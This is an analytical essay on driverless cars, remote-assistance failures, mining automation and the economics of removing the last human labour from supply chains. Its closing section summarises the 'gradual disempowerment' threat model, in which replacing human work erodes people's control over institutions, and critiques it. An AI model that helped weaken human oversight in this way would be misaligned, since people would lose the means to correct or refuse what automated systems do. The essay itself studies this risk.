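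Police also use hand signals to keep traffic away from danger. Gioino lists a Waymo that drove past police cars at a crime scene in Atlanta in February 2026 and another that blocked ambulances in Austin during a shooting in March. California now lets officials declare an electronic keep-out zone, which driverless cars must leave and not enter. The car then receives an instruction it can read directly instead of having to interpret a gesture, but only if an official has had time to send it.

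### Sorting the causes

The cases fall under several causes, and some belong under more than one.

| Cause | Cases | Basis for the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Perception or planning | School buses in autumn 2025, the flood, freeway closures, Cruise | Mostly companies' own accounts |
| Wrong human advice | Austin, 12 January 2026 | Preliminary federal report |
| Lost connection | Wuhan | Press accounts that Baidu has not confirmed |
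| Overloaded staff | San Francisco blackout | Filings by Waymo and the city |
| Common-cause failure | San Francisco blackout, Wuhan | The same sources |
| Not yet determined | Santa Monica | Investigations still open |

Software faults are also common-cause failures in a weaker sense. Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the school bus fault, because they all ran the same program. Every car can make the same mistake, but they don't all fail at the same moment, since each has to encounter a school bus first. Sharing a program also means that one correction can reach the whole fleet within days.

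Operators often present the car and the remote staff as two layers of protection. These are most useful when they fail independently. If a car handles 99% of difficult scenes and a worker correctly handles 99% of the rest, only one difficult scene in 10,000 goes wrong. A blackout, however, both makes the cars uncertain and takes away the workers' time to answer. On East Oltorf Street, the worker's wrong decision replaced the car's correct one, so adding a person made the outcome worse. And when a car doesn't detect that it needs help, as in the flood, it doesn't call on the remote staff at all.

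### From cases to rates

None of these cases shows how often such failures happen. To calculate a rate, investigators need to know how many times a car handled the same situation well, and they rarely do. Nobody outside Waymo knows how many stopped school buses its cars have met or how many questions about them its workers have answered correctly. Because Waymo keeps its assistance rate private, one wrong answer could be one out of 50 or one out of 50,000.

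The known cases are also a selective sample. The bus on East Oltorf Street had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms. A district without such cameras would record fewer violations by the same fleet. During the blackout, San Francisco identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars, while Waymo's logs contained 1,593 stoppages over roughly the same hours. Many of those stoppages were too short or harmless for anyone to report, but the gap shows that public records capture little of a fleet's behaviour.

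Comparing the number of incidents before and after a repair can mislead when the two periods differ in length. Most of the school bus incidents that NHTSA identified came after the correction of November 2025, but the fault had existed for only about two months before the correction, and the inquiry opened almost a year after it. If, for example, there were 20 incidents in the eight weeks before the correction and 40 in the next 32 school weeks, two-thirds would have come after it, yet the weekly number would have halved, from 2.5 to 1.25. The number per vehicle would have fallen further, because the fleet was growing. NHTSA's statement shows that the violations continued after the correction, but not whether they became less frequent.

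A single case can still disprove a general claim. The school bus answer refutes the assurance that a car will always reject dangerous advice, however rare such answers are. The Wuhan case refutes the idea that stopping is always the safe response. Regulators can also learn from cases what to count. After the blackout, San Francisco asked the state commission for the number, length and location of stoppages. Operators already send the commission stoppage data every quarter, but Waymo still claims confidentiality for its figures, except those for 20 December, which it released.

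## From automated sites to an economy without human labour

During the San Francisco blackout, a fire crew went to the substation, city dispatchers phoned Waymo, and staff and first responders retrieved the cars that couldn't drive away. Waymo's service depended on all these people, many of whom worked for other organisations. In an economy without human labour, machines would have to do this work too, and a successful driverless ride is very weak evidence that they could.

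### A task, a site and a supply chain

People use "fully autonomous" for claims of very different sizes, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it would need | Closest example so far |
|---|---|---|
| A machine does a task unaided | A log of every intervention, under conditions fixed in advance | A robotaxi trip with no human answer or recovery |
| A site runs unaided | All human hours spent on the site's work, there or elsewhere, over a period that includes deliveries, breakdowns and repairs | FANUC's machining halls at night and at weekends |
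| A supply chain builds, repairs, powers and directs itself | Human hours at every supplier, back to the mines and power stations, until the machines have replaced themselves at least once | None |

A 60-hour weekend without staff is too short to show whether a plant can cope with a bearing that wears out after a year. The plant may also depend on people having stacked the workpieces on Friday. FANUC's robots help to build more robots, but this is not a closed supply chain, because people still assemble some of the company's products and its factories buy metal, electricity and electronics from outside.

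Economists can estimate the labour in a whole supply chain by tracing what each industry buys from the others and adding up the hours worked at every stage. For the chain to run without human labour, that total would have to be close to zero. An intervention log from one factory can't show this because it covers only that factory.

### How the remaining labour limits output

Suppose a product takes 100 hours of human work across its whole supply chain, and machines take over 95 of them. The same workforce can then make at most 20 times as many, because each one still takes five hours. If machines take over a share s of labour hours, output per worker can rise at most by a factor of:

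1 ÷ (1 − s)

| Share of hours automated | Largest possible rise in output per worker |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times |

Near the bottom of the table, small omissions have large effects. An analyst who overlooks one hour in every 100, such as time worked by a supplier's technician, will report 99% instead of 98% and double the apparent limit.

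The gain in output per worker also depends on which workers are counted. In a driverless mine, about eight control-room staff can replace roughly 100 drivers for 25 trucks, a cut of 92%. That would allow 12.5 times the output per worker in haulage. But if the drivers did a fifth of all the work at the mine, the mine's total hours fall by only 18%, and output per worker across the mine can rise by no more than about 23%. The extra technicians would reduce that gain further.

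The formula assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining work, and that this work still takes the same human hours per unit. Better tools could speed it up and raise the limit. Output may also fall short of the limit if demand is too low. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. That would be the tenfold rise in the table. Gans replies that law firms, for example, might employ fewer lawyers unless lower prices or better service bring in enough new clients.

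### Why the last tasks matter so much

The economist Michael Kremer modelled production in which one bad step can ruin everything. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name from the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, a product needs n tasks, and each task has a quality q, the share of the product's full value that it keeps, on average, after that task. Expected output is:

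k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Here k is the amount of capital, α measures how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. Extra quantity can't make up for poor quality, just as two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one. Because the qualities multiply, a product with 100 tasks, each done at 99% quality, keeps only 37% of its value on average, compared with 90% at 99.9% quality.

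Suppose a good's value depends on the quality of ten tasks multiplied together. If nine have a quality of 90%, raising the tenth from 90% to 99% adds 3.5% of the good's full value. If machines have already brought the other nine to 99%, the same improvement adds 8.2%, more than twice as much. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) conclude in *O-Ring Automation* that partial automation can therefore raise workers' income, as people concentrate on the bottlenecks that remain. But automating the last task also becomes more rewarding, so this effect doesn't protect a human job for ever.

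Kremer's model suits a shuttle better than a warehouse, where a robot can put a difficult item aside and carry on. For a whole economy, a more useful model is the one by Aghion, Jones and Jones in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In it, machines do the automated tasks and people do the rest. The model treats different kinds of output as poor substitutes, so a glut of one can't make up for a shortage of another.

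Automation then has two opposing effects on labour's share of income. As machines take over more tasks, a larger share of income goes to their owners. But automated goods become cheap, so people spend a smaller share of their income on them and more on whatever still needs labour. Economists call this tendency Baumol's cost disease. Growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The share of tasks done by people falls towards zero, yet labour still earns about two-thirds of all income. This stable labour share requires a particular pace of automation, and Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that economists don't know enough to predict the pace.

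Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while the output of all other tasks stayed the same. If the automated tasks account for a share s of GDP, total output rises by a factor of:

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task's output can replace another's. Jones and Tonetti use a value of 0.3. At that value, infinite productivity in a third of the economy, an amount equal to roughly half of what people now earn from work, would raise GDP by only 18%.

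For 95% automation, the result depends enormously on σ and on what the freed workers do.

| Assumption | Rise in output from automating 95% |
|---|---|
| Remaining output stays the same, σ = 0.3 | 3.6 times |
| Remaining output stays the same, σ = 0.5 | 20 times |
| Remaining output stays the same, σ = 0.75 | 8,000 times |
| Freed workers all move to the remaining tasks, σ = 0.3 | 72 times |

The last row extends the model to an economy in which, at the start, people do every task and all tasks are equally important. Its figure is higher than the 20 times given by the labour formula because unlimited automated goods can replace a little of the human work in each unit of output. Whether truck drivers can become electricians or nurses may therefore matter as much as how well driverless trucks drive.

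Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth, which reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075 if machines keep improving as they have across American private business. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, income in the model becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income can't be a literal forecast, but it shows how much the model's results depend on the last few tasks. The calibration is also shaky, because Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call "heroic".

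History gives the weak-links view some support. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog that summarises a related essay by Charles Jones, notes that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Desktop computing power has increased about 100-million-fold since the early 1970s without changing that trend. However, computers have never before been able to do most of the remaining work, so growth could still depart from the trend.

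### Labour per tonne of iron ore

Western Australia is a good place to look for automation's effect on total employment. Evans's *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* reports that Rio Tinto's truck fleet in the Pilbara is more than 90% autonomous and that the Roy Hill mine finished converting all 78 of its trucks in late 2025. Yet the state's iron ore mines had a record 67,678 full-time equivalent jobs on site in 2025–26, according to the Department of Mines, Petroleum and Exploration's *Economic indicators* (2026).

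Labour per tonne of iron ore mined in Western Australia rose by about 4% between 2023–24 and 2024–25. The Department of Mines, Petroleum and Exploration's *Western Australian Mineral and Petroleum Statistics Digest 2024–25* (2026) gives 864 million tonnes of iron ore and 65,496 jobs. At the department's 2,000 hours per job, that is 9.1 minutes of on-site work per tonne. A year earlier the mines produced 866 million tonnes, according to the Department of Energy, Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety's *Mineral and Petroleum Statistics Digest 2023–24* (2025), with almost 2,500 fewer jobs, or about 8.7 minutes per tonne.

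Labour time per tonne probably hasn't fallen much since. The Market Online reports that exports reached a record 889 million tonnes in calendar year 2025. Dividing the 2025–26 workforce by that tonnage again gives 9.1 minutes per tonne, though the two periods only partly overlap.

These figures show that an industry can automate much of its haulage and still employ more people than ever. That doesn't mean driverless trucks fail to save labour. The job counts include people building new mines, and depleted pits, cyclones and heavy rain held back Rio Tinto's output in 2024–25. Mines had also converted many of their trucks before these years, so some of the saving came earlier. A fair test would follow the same mines for a decade or more and adjust for ore quality and haul length.

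### Labour removed and labour moved

The department's job counts exclude people in administrative locations away from the mines, so they probably leave out controllers at places like Rio Tinto's operations centre in Perth, which directs trucks more than 1,500 km away. If a driver moved from a cab to a control room there, the official count would fall by one even though the work had only changed location.

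Automation removes labour when it reduces the total hours of work needed per tonne, wherever people do that work. This can happen without anybody losing a job. Mining Magazine reports that automation has made particular roles obsolete, but that mines usually redeploy the workers because labour is scarce. A driver who starts supervising driverless trucks is still part of the labour of haulage, but if the driver transfers to a new gold mine, the trucks have saved labour.

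Evans reports that many former drivers and drill operators at the Boddington gold mine now supervise machines from a control room, while others chose to leave. An Australian skills body expects the number of truck drivers to fall by more than 10% by 2028. This forecast covers only one occupation and excludes the technicians and controllers whom mines will hire.

### The labour and cost of a robotaxi ride

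The human labour per robotaxi ride can be estimated roughly, but only with assumptions about depot work. Waymo's figures for February 2026 imply 19 rides per car per day and ten miles of driving per ride, including empty miles. At 15 mph, a human driver would take 40 minutes to drive that distance. Waymo had 1.8 minutes of remote staff time per ride. If cleaning, charging and repairs take two hours of staff time per car per day, they add 6.3 minutes per ride, bringing total labour to 8.1 minutes. At four hours per car, the total is 14.4 minutes.

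People would therefore still do between a fifth and just over a third as much work per robotaxi ride as a driver does. This is close to the cost model by Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, in which 24% to 43% of frontline taxi jobs remained. By the labour formula, that range allows 2.3 to 4.2 times as many rides per frontline worker. That would be a large saving, but far less than 20 times. The comparison slightly understates the labour that robotaxis save, because a taxi with a driver also needs cleaning and repairs.

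Including engineers' time could add considerably to the total labour per ride. If 2,000 engineers (an assumed number) each worked 40 hours a week on a service with 400,000 weekly rides, they would add 12 minutes per ride. With ten times as many rides and the same number of engineers, they would add 1.2 minutes. The labour per ride may fall a great deal through growth alone, even if the cars need just as much help.

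At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, 40 minutes of driving costs $16.70, while 8.1 to 14.4 minutes of support costs $3.40 to $6.00. The full cost of a trip also includes the car, its sensors, the depot and the engineers. We can't work out the cost of an extra trip from the losses at Pony AI and WeRide, because both companies are expanding fast. A useful figure would separate the cost of running today's cars from the cost of entering new cities and developing the next model.

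### The case for full automation

The most ambitious version of this case comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that once machines can do all physical work, factories full of robots could build more factories and robots without being slowed by a shortage of labour. The machines would need to be able to make every type of machine among them collectively, but no single robot would have to copy itself.

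Davidson and Hadshar expect three stages. In the first, AI systems use cameras and sensors to direct each human worker. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, by making workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and by moving office workers into manual jobs. In the second stage, robots replace the manual workers. In the third, very small machines build things with atomic precision.

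Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial speed of the second stage in two ways. One uses data on US manufacturers, which added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (Davidson and Hadshar print billions, but the ratio is the same). If all that output went into new equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to about one year.

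The other estimate starts with a $100,000 robot that does the work of a labourer paid $40,000 a year, but around the clock and twice as productively. Its work is worth $240,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. Allowing for the time and cost of building new factories raises the estimate to a year or two, and cheap AI labour might halve that. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and in its appendix they settle on a few years. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a later conversation between Davidson and William MacAskill, considers doubling times as short as a week and the limits natural resources would set.

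Experience with real robots suggests a slower start. In Figure's package-sorting test, an observer concluded that continuous work needed three robots taking turns. Three robots would cost $300,000, which raises the five months to 15, before any allowance for new factories. The manufacturing estimate also leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that would have to grow. Davidson and Hadshar recognise that other physical capital could slow growth. These objections affect the speed more than the conclusion, because if robots could do every physical task, a doubling time of five years would still transform the economy within a few decades.

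The assumption that robots can do everything goes furthest beyond the evidence from deployment. Figure's robot at BMW did a single loading task, and nobody has shown a group of robots that can build, install and repair all the machines in even one factory.

Better evidence for full automation is that companies can overcome bottlenecks when they work on them, as with the automatic battery swaps at the Yimin mine and the laundry-folding robot. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises Jones and Tonetti's model for assuming that new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, when real companies have strong reasons to direct research at whatever is holding them back. Coey also suggests counting AI systems as extra workers, which could ease the shortage of human labour that limits growth in the model.

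Remote assistance seems an obvious job for such digital workers. A large AI model in a data centre could answer requests from hundreds of cars at once, which would have helped during the San Francisco blackout. It wouldn't help cars that had lost their connection, as those in Wuhan reportedly had. And if the model and the car were trained on the same data, they might make the same mistakes, such as misreading a school bus. A company could test the idea by having a model answer past requests and comparing its answers with the staff's, especially where the staff were wrong.

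AI agents could also plan repairs by reading fault codes, ordering parts and telling a technician what to do, though the technician would still have to replace the part. If diagnosis and paperwork take up half of repair time, automating them completely would let each technician do twice as many repairs. This is close to Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, in which AI directs human workers, and it seems much closer to happening than a mine with no technicians.

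### The case for lasting human work

A large fleet meets rare events often enough for engineers to train the software on them, which weakens the usual reason for expecting that people will always be needed. Something that happens once in ten million miles would happen to Waymo's cars about every two and a half weeks at their February 2026 mileage. Events of a new kind, such as a major earthquake, are harder to prepare for because there may be no useful examples. People can also handle such events badly, so the argument for keeping people is strongest where they have information or skills that the machines lack.

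Physical repair is a stronger reason to need people, at least for now. Faults vary, parts seize up, and a technician may have to reach behind a panel that wasn't designed for robots. Repair robots would need repairs too, but the extra work can stay small. If each hour of robot work requires six minutes of robot repair, and the repair robots need the same care, all the repairs add only about 11% to robot time. People would be needed only for faults that no robot could fix.

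A company can be liable for a death caused by one of its cars without paying someone to watch every car, although liability is often given as another reason for keeping human staff. Laws create more work when they require staff directly, as California's SB 1246 will. A legislature could keep such rules long after the machines stopped needing help, or repeal them the following year, so nobody can predict from the technology alone how long these jobs will last.

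People pay for some services partly because a human provides them. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that may stay human for decades, including playing professional sport, running a kindergarten class and helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. They also list rewiring a renovated building, though there the obstacle is the skill required rather than a preference for humans. That preference seems to protect taxi drivers much less, since many people already choose driverless rides.

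This side goes beyond the evidence when it treats today's human jobs as permanent. The deployments show what people still do, and several of those jobs have already shrunk. The change could also be enormous even if some human work lasts. If each unit of output still took 1% of today's labour hours, each worker could produce up to 100 times as much. The two sides disagree most about the last few percent of human labour, where there is the least evidence.

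### Influence without labour

Labour also gives people influence, because employers and governments need their cooperation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that replacing human work and thought could gradually weaken this influence, without any machine seizing power. People would lose some of their formal means of control, and institutions would lose the informal restraint of needing people to take part. Workers who object to an order can refuse it, strike or leave. If enough machines can do the work, these actions no longer stop it, and institutions may drift away from what people want.

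Autor and Thompson (2026) raise a related worry in *Beyond Job Displacement*, that an end to labour scarcity would make it hard to organise society, distribute income and keep democracy stable. This concern applies even without full automation. In Aghion and colleagues' model, labour can keep two-thirds of all income while doing a vanishing share of the tasks, but nothing in the model guarantees that this income would be widely shared or that workers would keep their bargaining power.

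Driverless mines show on a small scale how automation leaves fewer people in a position to object. In a manned mine, any driver could slow down on a wet road or refuse to use it. With driverless trucks, a few people in a control room and whoever wrote the software make that judgement instead. The driverless mine may well be safer overall.

Automated sites are still far from a society that people no longer control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of such a society, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and identifies their shared assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. But governments have interrupted driverless cars several times, as China did with new permits after the Wuhan stoppage and California did on its freeways. Those decisions were fairly easy to make because passengers could still find a human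 driver. They would be much harder in a city where nobody drove for a living.
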